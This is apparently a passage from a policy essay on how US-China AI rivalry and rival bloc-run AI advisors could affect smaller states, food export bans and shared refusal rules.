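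Smaller states could also lose their bargaining power if the United States and China eased their rivalry. In late September 2026 the two countries announced a dialogue on AI, in which they might agree on limits to that rivalry. If they also agreed not to outbid each other, smaller states would lose their leverage without having had any part in the talks. A safety agreement could still be worth that loss to them, since a dangerous race would endanger them too. Scholars and officials at the July conference had also called for common rules. One of them, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, urged international bodies to make national systems compatible and prevent global rules from fragmenting, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026).

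### Two advisors and one rice harvest

Neither bloc has built a shared advisor, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. If each had one, a rice importer's vote in one bloc would protect it only against that bloc's advisor. If the American advisor refused to help an exporter design a ban on rice exports, the exporter could ask the Chinese one, just as a customer in Bostrom's market who was refused an answer by one company could buy it from a competitor.

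The effect grows with the number of advisors. If each of three blocs had a 70% chance of adopting a rule against helping with food export bans, and decided independently, all three would adopt it only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the other 66% of cases, an exporter with access to all three could find one that would help. The blocs would not decide independently, though, because they might copy each other's rules or loosen their own to compete for members.

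Exclusive membership would reduce this problem. If the American warning became policy and each state could use only one advisor, an exporter could not switch advisors. The importer would then need a vote in the exporter's bloc, a bloc it might have avoided for other reasons. India, which is currently outside the Chinese organisation, has the software industry to build its own system and might not need either bloc's advisor.

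Two advisors would also let importers compare answers. If one put the chance of a rice ban next spring at 20% and the other at 60%, an importing government would know to ask more questions before deciding when to buy. Each bloc would have an interest in exposing bias in the other's advice. But agreement between the advisors would be only weak evidence that they were right, because developers would train both on much of the same text, with the same gaps about places such as Chad. A poor state might have access to only one advisor.

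Rivalry could also make both advisors more dangerous to outsiders. Members of each bloc would want to know how to get ahead of the other, and fear of falling behind would make both sides reluctant to pause for safety tests or refuse military questions. The civilian limit in Shanghai would not prevent this, since a government could put military questions to a national system instead.

The blocs would probably protect their own members first. A treaty might bar an advisor from helping one member restrict food sales to another, because few states would join without some such promise. This protection would give importers a good reason to join, and exporters a reason to direct their restrictions at states that had stayed out. A state in neither bloc could then face export bans planned with the help of either advisor, and no rule would prohibit them.

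A state courted by both blocs would be better protected if both advisors refused the same list of requests than if it could only choose between the blocs. The blocs could negotiate the list without merging their advisors or sharing secrets, and inspectors could test both advisors with the same forbidden questions. The UN's yearly Dialogue could let outsiders propose items, though only the two blocs could put the list into effect.
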